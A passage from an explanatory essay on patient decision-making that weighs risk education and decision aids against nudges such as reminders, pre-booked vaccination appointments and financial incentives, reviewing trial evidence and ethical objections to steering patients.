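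More accurate risk perception also doesn't change the decision of patients whose original estimate, though wrong, was on the correct side of the treatment threshold. The trials don't report how many patients misjudged their risk by enough to make the wrong choice.

No trial in the Cochrane review measured a clinical outcome, according to Henrard. Of the 25 that checked whether patients stuck to the option they chose, 20 found no significant effect. Cheng and colleagues found no effect on what patients reported about their health, such as quality of life and anxiety. These results don't show that aids fail, since a patient choosing between two reasonable treatments might be about as healthy after either, and regret is similarly low with or without an aid. But while there is good evidence that aids give patients accurate probabilities, there is little that they bring patients' choices closer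 to those a rational patient would make.

Information does least for patients whose problem isn't a lack of it, such as the vaccine opponents who seemed to ignore the probabilities even after looking at them. Patients may also prefer not to know the risks, and under Montgomery a doctor doesn't have to discuss them with someone who has made this clear. A better leaflet can't do much for present-biased patients either, since they already intend to take their pills.

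Simple aids such as pictures can help patients remember information. Stefanescu Schmidt and colleagues describe an experiment in which healthy volunteers recalled 14% of a list of ways to manage cancer symptoms without pictures and 85% with them. But they say such aids have so far had modest effects on understanding and recall, and suggest that patients in a short, stressful appointment rely on quick intuition, which more information does little to change.

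### Gigerenzer's case for teaching people about risk

Gigerenzer, the leading supporter of ecological rationality, argues that governments should teach people to handle risk instead of steering them towards the choices that experts prefer. If people fail a problem stated in percentages but solve it in natural frequencies, the percentages were largely at fault, and it is too early to call people incurably biased. *Beyond Fracture Probability* cites evidence that even children can work out what a test result means from natural frequencies, though they fail with probabilities.

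He also doubts that the people who would do the steering understand risk any better. Citing Gigerenzer's work with Adrian Edwards, Stefanescu Schmidt and colleagues say that doctors, like patients, have trouble judging the likelihood of cancer from a test result and its false positive rate. A well-meaning doctor who thinks a positive mammogram means a 90% chance of cancer would steer a woman wrongly. Those who publish the evidence may also mislead doctors, and Gigerenzer and his colleagues called reporting only relative risks the first "sin" against transparent reporting. Steering also helps with only one decision at a time, whereas someone who has learned to ask "out of how many?" can ask it about the next leaflet or advertisement.

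The argument for statistical education is stronger on patients' understanding, where evidence from risk formats and decision aids supports it, than on their behaviour. Stefanescu Schmidt and colleagues mention that even economists with a good knowledge of statistics relied on rules of thumb about their own health when they could have used the evidence. Gigerenzer could answer that a good rule of thumb is sometimes better than a calculation, but then the choice wasn't good because of statistical education. Education is also slow. It may greatly help children who will be patients in forty years, but someone having an operation next month needs a decision aid and a doctor with time to go through it.

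Gigerenzer and those who prefer to steer patients' choices disagree most about patients who understand the figures and still seem to choose against their own interests. His approach leaves these patients alone. That is much easier to accept when a patient understands a vaccine but dreads it than when a patient means to take a blood pressure pill every day and never does.

For patients who have the numbers wrong, though, teaching has an advantage over steering, because errors about risk go in both directions. An icon array with one coloured figure can reassure a patient who fears a rare side effect and show another that screening will probably not save their life. A hospital that steered both patients the same way would make one of them worse off.

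## Steering patients: defaults, reminders and incentives

When a leaflet can't help, a health service can change patients' situation rather than their beliefs, by booking an appointment, sending a text message or paying them for each dose they take. Bookings and messages are nudges, which influence choices by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any option or changing its price much. Payments change the price, so they aren't strictly nudges, but behavioural economists design them around the same biases.

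### How each one works

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Someone who does nothing about a vaccine usually goes without it, but if the clinic books them an appointment and explains how to cancel, they have a slot without doing anything.

Suppose a vaccine is worth 1.3 to a patient who gives anything after today only 0.7 of its full weight (β = 0.7). Phoning to book takes an effort of 0.4 and going to the clinic takes 0.8, so the vaccine is just worth having. But the effort of calling today counts in full, while the later benefit minus the effort of the visit counts as only 0.7 × (1.3 − 0.8) = 0.35, so the patient puts off the call, perhaps for ever. If the clinic has already booked the appointment, the patient has only to make the visit, an effort of 0.8 for a benefit that counts as 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91, and goes. A default may also work because patients take it as advice, or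 because it weakens omission bias, since refusing now takes an action too.

A reminder is meant for people who forget or are thinking about something else, which probably wasn't the problem in the Punjab trial.

An incentive brings part of the benefit forward. In the earlier example, the patient on the day values the pill's benefit at 0.09 less than the bother of taking it, so a reward worth 0.10 that evening is enough. If the same reward comes a few months later, the patient values it at only 0.07 and skips the pill. Some schemes pay by lottery because people tend to overweight small chances of winning.

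### The case for steering

The economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein called this approach libertarian paternalism in 2003. It is paternalist because a planner tries to make people better off by their own standards, and libertarian because anyone can easily refuse. Kessler and Zhang explain that present bias counts as a mistake on this view because a patient who could commit today to taking tomorrow's pill would do so.

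In the same year Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and three colleagues proposed a similar idea, asymmetric paternalism. A policy should greatly help people who make errors and cost rational people little or nothing. Leaving out any effect on companies' profits, their test is

p × B − (1 − p) × C − I > 0

Here p is the share of people who would otherwise err, B is what each of them gains, C is what each rational person loses, and I is the cost per person of running the policy. If I is close to zero, the policy passes when p is above C / (B + C). This is the treatment threshold formula, with the share of people who err in place of the probability of illness. In the vaccine example, a patient who would have put off the call gains 1.3 − 0.8 = 0.5. If everyone else loses 0.02 by reading the letter and perhaps cancelling, the letter is worth sending if at least 3.8% of recipients would otherwise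 have put off a vaccine they wanted.

Loewenstein, Troyen Brennan and Kevin Volpp applied the idea to health in 2007. They proposed using biases that usually harm patients to help them instead, for example by offering small, immediate rewards to people who give too much weight to the present.

### Reminders to get vaccinated

Researchers have tested reminders in megastudies, which Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, define as field experiments that compare many treatments in one large sample using the same measured outcome. In an early megastudy, nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients got either one of 22 text messages about flu vaccination or no message. Every message raised vaccination, and the most effective one told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you". Duckworth and Milkman warn that the best-performing treatment in a megastudy will usually look more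 effective than it is, because it probably also benefited from luck.

*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with 3.66 million patients of the American chain CVS who had already had their first COVID-19 vaccinations. In November 2022 the researchers randomly assigned them to get no message or one of eight sets of texts about a booster. One set also offered a free taxi ride to the pharmacy and back. Afterwards, the researchers asked 199 members of the public and 163 behavioural scientists to guess the results.

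| Vaccinated within 30 days | No message | Reminder only | Reminder and free ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's median forecast | (told 5.3%) | 17.5% | 25.4% |
| Scientists' median forecast | (told 5.3%) | 8.7% | 11.9% |
| Actual result | 5.1% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The eight sets of texts raised booster uptake by an average of 1.05 percentage points, so the pharmacy had to text about 95 people for each extra booster. Even if the messages cost ten cents a person, that is less than $10 per booster. The texts also raised flu vaccination, which they didn't mention, by 0.34 points. The most effective message suggested a time and place based on the patient's last vaccination, but it raised uptake by only a quarter of a point more than the least effective one.

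The free ride added nothing, so for these patients attention seems to have been a bigger obstacle than transport. This may not be true of people who have never been vaccinated, since everyone in the trial had reached a clinic before. The researchers also counted only vaccinations at CVS. If some of those patients would otherwise have gone to their own doctor, the true gain is below 1.05 points.

A reminder might only bring forward a vaccination that would have happened anyway. At CVS, the gain was still 0.90 percentage points after 90 days, so most of it probably came from people who would not otherwise have been vaccinated. But in *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence*, Patel, Fogel and colleagues (2022) texted a reserved date to staff of an American health system who had a deadline for vaccination. After two weeks, the vaccination rate among staff who got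 the texts was 4.9 percentage points higher than among their colleagues. After four weeks, there was no significant difference.

A late vaccine dose leaves a baby unprotected, so vaccinating children on time is a benefit in itself. *The AuTOMATIC trial* (Currie, Totterdell and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,993 Australian parents to receive no reminder or a text with one of 12 combinations of wording and timing. Reminders raised on-time vaccination by about 6 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 11). Messages that gave a reason, such as protecting the child or the community, seemed to work better than a plain notice. There was no clear difference between texts sent two weeks before the due date and those sent one week after it.

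### Appointments made in advance

A pre-booked appointment does more than a reminder because it removes the task of booking. *Interventions for COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* describes a trial by Katya Tentori and colleagues with 2,000 people aged 50 to 59 in a part of Italy where vaccine hesitancy was common. Half got a letter explaining how to book an appointment, and the other half got a letter with an appointment date, time and place and instructions for changing them.

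In Uppsala County, Sweden, everyone born in 1971 or earlier got a letter with a COVID-19 vaccination appointment, while younger people got a text telling them to book one. Varotsis, Hammar and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of COVID-19 vaccination appointment letters on uptake by sociodemographic characteristics*, compared people born just before and just after the cut-off, who should differ only in the kind of invitation they got. They found a jump in uptake at the cut-off in Uppsala, but no similar jump at that age in two neighbouring counties.

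Daicampi, Cesaro and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging healthcare workers*, studied flu vaccination at a large Italian hospital, where managers chose which units got appointments.

| Who | Booked for themselves | Had an appointment booked | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| American university staff, flu, 2010 | 33% | 45% | 11.7 |
| Italians aged 50 to 59, COVID-19 | 9.9% | 13.1% | 3.2 |
| Swedes born around 1971, COVID-19 | 92.0% | 93.9% | 2.0 |
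| Italian hospital staff, flu | 18.5% | 24.7% | 4.0 after allowing for the rise in other units |

In Sweden, the letter led about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated to get the vaccine. The gain there looks the smallest because only 8% of people would have gone unvaccinated. In the Italian trial, the letter led fewer than one in 25 of those who would otherwise not have gone to get vaccinated. A default probably does most for people who want the vaccine but haven't got round to it, and they may have been more common among the unvaccinated in Sweden. Physicians at the Italian hospital didn't respond at all on average, though the estimate for them was very imprecise.

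Takebayashi, Namba and colleagues (2024), in *How can we promote vaccination of the mass population?*, report that the one city in a Japanese prefecture that booked appointments for working-age adults vaccinated 89% of them, compared with 73% to 83% in eight other cities. With only one such city, the difference could easily have another cause, such as an energetic mayor. The study is more useful for judging whether people will ignore appointments they never asked for. About 11% missed their first-dose appointment without warning and 15% their second, and the city received no complaints. Takebayashi and colleagues cite a no-show rate of 52% for flu vaccines, so a clinic may have to overbook.

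Defaults are much better suited to one-time events than to daily medication. A pharmacy can send repeat prescriptions automatically, but the patient still has to take the tablets.

### Paying patients

Paying people to get vaccinated has had mixed results. In a Swedish trial, a payment of $24 raised COVID-19 vaccination by 4.2 percentage points, according to *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), who report the trial in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, also tested three nudges that gave people information or asked them to think about the benefits. The nudges seemed to raise intentions to get vaccinated by 1.8 points, but the 1.2-point rise in vaccination could have been chance. In the United States, Milkman and colleagues report that cash had no measurable effect on COVID-19 vaccination.

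Smoking is harder to change than a vaccination decision, and the payments offered to quitters are larger. Volpp and colleagues (2009) offered half of 878 smokers at a large company up to $750 for completing a course on quitting, giving up, and staying off cigarettes for another six months. About six months after the last payment, 9.4% of those offered money were not smoking, more than double the 3.6% among the others, but over 90% of them still smoked.

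*Changing health behaviors using financial incentives* (Vlaev, King and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that paid people £15 for each dose of an antipsychotic drug. Paid patients took 85% of their doses and unpaid patients took 71%, but the difference disappeared when the payments stopped. One would expect this if payments cover a daily shortfall in the benefit of taking the drug but don't change patients' values or habits.

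I.M. Matters (2024), a magazine for American internists, reports a trial of cardiac rehabilitation, a course of supervised exercise and advice after heart trouble. Most of the 192 patients had low incomes or little education. The share who completed at least 30 of the 36 sessions was 11% with usual care, 25% with a case manager to help with problems, 42% with payment, and 62% with both. The groups were small, with only 36 patients in usual care, but the 51-point difference between usual care and the combined approach is too large to be explained by group size.

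Getting patients to take their medicines after a heart attack has been harder. In HeartStrong, a trial that Volpp, Andrea Troxel and colleagues published in 2017, 1,509 patients received either usual care or a year-long programme of electronic pill bottles, a daily lottery for those who took their drugs, and support from a friend or relative. Average adherence was 46% with the programme and 42% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients in the programme were no less likely to die or return to hospital with a heart or artery problem (hazard ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.52). The interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit, but a four-point gain in adherence is unlikely to produce one.

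One possible reason for the difference is that rehabilitation happens at a fixed time, with staff who notice when a patient is absent, while patients usually take pills with nobody watching. Patients also miss pills for reasons a small prize can't fix, such as side effects or doubt that the drugs work. Fanaroff, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *A pilot randomized clinical trial of gamification to increase medication adherence*, tested a points game with people who had been missing blood pressure pills or statins. Players started each week with 90 points and lost 10 for each day they didn't report taking their medicine. They reported taking about 80% of their pills, as did patients who got only daily texts. The trial had 43 patients, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The recruitment may be more informative, since only 7% of eligible patients enrolled, and those who didn't enroll had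 higher blood pressure than those who did.

The game relied on loss aversion, which hasn't reliably made incentives stronger. In a trial that Vlaev and colleagues describe, university students were more likely to be tested for chlamydia when researchers presented the reward as a gain (10.5%) than as a loss (7.1%). Lotteries have done no better. In the same trial, 22.8% of students took the test when offered a £5 voucher, compared with 2.8% when offered a chance to win £200 and 1.5% when offered nothing.

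Another trial used lotteries to reward overweight university employees for walking 7,000 steps a day. One lottery gave a 1 in 4 chance of $5 and another a 1 in 400 chance of $500, so both were worth $1.25 on average. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, including diminishing sensitivity, imply that people should value the $500 lottery at about $7.50 and the $5 lottery at about $1.20. But neither clearly worked better than no payment. Only a third lottery, with a mixture of small and medium prizes, clearly did, and its effect faded when the payments ended. The 1992 formula isn't reliable for chances as small as 1 in 400, and people who play every day learn how rarely anyone wins.

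### How large is the average effect?

Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 440 estimates of the effects of nudges, in areas from health to finance, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If people's inclination to be vaccinated follows a bell curve, and everyone above a certain point gets vaccinated, an effect of this size would raise the share vaccinated from 50% to about 67%.

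Maximilian Maier and colleagues soon replied that the published studies were a biased selection. After correcting for this, they estimated the average effect at 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. An effect of 0.04 would raise the share from 50% to less than 52%.

Publication bias can easily create a gap of this size. Suppose a nudge really adds one percentage point, and many small trials test it, each with a standard error of three points. Only about one trial in 20 will show a significant gain, and the average gain in those trials will be about 7 points. If journals publish only those trials, readers will think the nudge works seven times as well as it does.

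Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided selective publication by obtaining every trial that two American "nudge units" had run for governments, 126 trials with 23 million people. The average gain was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute much of the difference to selective publication. But the units mostly changed letters and emails, so we can learn little about defaults from their results.

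On the scale that Mertens and Maier used, the CVS reminders had an effect of about 0.09, the Swedish and Italian COVID-19 appointments about 0.15, and the American appointments in 2010 about 0.3. An average of 0.43 is therefore far too high for nudges towards vaccination, and 0.04 is somewhat too low for the best-tested ones. But an average over cafeteria layouts, pension forms and vaccine letters isn't much help to a health service, which needs a trial of the letter it plans to send. A small effect isn't much of a reason to reject text messages, which cost almost nothing, but it is a stronger reason not to rely on them alone.

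### Does steering respect patients?

John Stuart Mill opposed compelling competent adults for their own good, but he allowed others to reason with them, persuade them or plead with them. A reminder is well within those limits, and so is a letter explaining why a vaccine matters.

Defaults are harder to defend in this way, because part of their effect comes from people who don't think about the matter. *Climbing the 'ladder of intrusiveness'* ranks nudges as more intrusive than open persuasion because they can influence people more or less outside their awareness. For most medical care, though, patients still have to consent. A patient with a pre-booked vaccination has to turn up, hear about the risks and agree to the injection. Refusing also seems to be easy, since 993 of the 2,967 staff with appointments at the Italian hospital returned a slip declining them. The objection is stronger against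 presumed consent to organ donation, where someone who does nothing never makes a decision.

Critics call payments bribes, or object to rewarding people for looking after themselves. Vlaev and colleagues also mention the worry that money crowds out other motives, so that people do less than before once payments stop. In the antipsychotic trial, adherence fell back to the level of the patients who had never been paid, but not below it. A more serious concern is that £15 matters much more to a poor patient, who may accept a drug with bad side effects to get it. This would be a reason to pay only for treatment that the patient has already agreed to.

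The economist Robert Sugden objects to how planners judge whether people are better off. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he argued in 2016 that behavioural economists picture each person as an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychology. Planners then claim to serve this inner agent, but Sugden thinks there is no evidence that it exists. Someone might choose whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter, and perfect reasoning wouldn't reveal which one they "really" prefer.

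His objection, applied to the pill, is that the patient wants to take it the evening before and wants to skip it in the morning, so a planner who sides with the evening preference is choosing between two real preferences. This is a good reason for caution, especially since few patients in Punjab chose to put up money to bind themselves. But a planner can often ask patients what they want. If a patient signs up for reminders or agrees to a reward scheme, the planner doesn't need a theory of the inner agent to justify it. Someone who forgot an appointment they wanted to keep is an even easier case, because they never wanted to miss it. The objection is strongest where the options are close and people's values seem to form as they choose, as with surgery or radiotherapy for lung cancer.

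### Steering harder, or instead of something better

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that mild paternalism tends to lead to harsher kinds. Once there is a default that patients can easily refuse, making refusal harder looks like a small step, and a mandate then looks like another. Planners also have biases, and may care too much about quick results. Small effects could also lead to harsher measures, because a government that gains three percentage points from a letter may conclude that it has to push harder.

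Italy's COVID-19 campaign seems to fit Rizzo and Whitman's warning that nudges can lead to compulsion, but the government would probably have turned to compulsion in a pandemic even if it had never tried a nudge. It went from appeals and easy booking to requiring certificates at work, and in January 2022 it made vaccination compulsory for people over 50. That requirement lapsed in June, which shows that a government that tightens its measures quickly can also relax them. The warning is still a reason to fix in advance how easy refusal must be, for example one text message with no questions.

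In a 2022 article, Nick Chater and Loewenstein argue that fixes aimed at individuals, which they call the "i-frame", have drawn attention away from changes to the system, the "s-frame". This is partly self-criticism, since Loewenstein helped to invent asymmetric paternalism. They say companies that profit from unhealthy products willingly support programmes that treat obesity or smoking as a matter of personal choice. In an experiment that David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein published in 2019, people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a green-energy nudge, though telling them how little the nudge would achieve could prevent this effect.

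That experiment was about climate policy, and nobody seems to have shown the same for patients. Structural fixes aren't always better either. Free rides added nothing at CVS, and free drugs after a heart attack raised adherence by only about five percentage points. But Chater and Loewenstein are right about the size of the effects. No text message has come close to the effect of paying for rehabilitation and providing a case manager, though that costs much more and takes staff.

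### Some default must be chosen

Thaler and Sunstein's main reply to all these critics is that nobody can avoid steering. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and a clinic either books vaccination appointments for people or waits for them to call. A clinic that waits makes going unvaccinated the default, and it is as responsible for the people who never call as a clinic that books appointments is for the people it books.

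This reply is convincing about defaults, but a health service doesn't have to send texts or run lotteries, so each of those needs its own justification. The reply also doesn't settle which default to choose. Instead of setting a default, a service could make people decide, for example with a form that they can't submit without ticking yes or no, but this takes everyone's time and some people would rather not be asked.

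A reasonable rule is to choose the default that most informed people would choose for themselves. In Uppsala, 92% of people born in 1972 got vaccinated without a pre-booked appointment, so pre-booking would probably have suited most of them. At the Italian hospital, fewer than one in five staff without appointments got the flu vaccine there, and many of those with appointments wrote back to refuse. Pre-booking is harder to defend there as a service to the staff, and a better justification is that it protects their patients.
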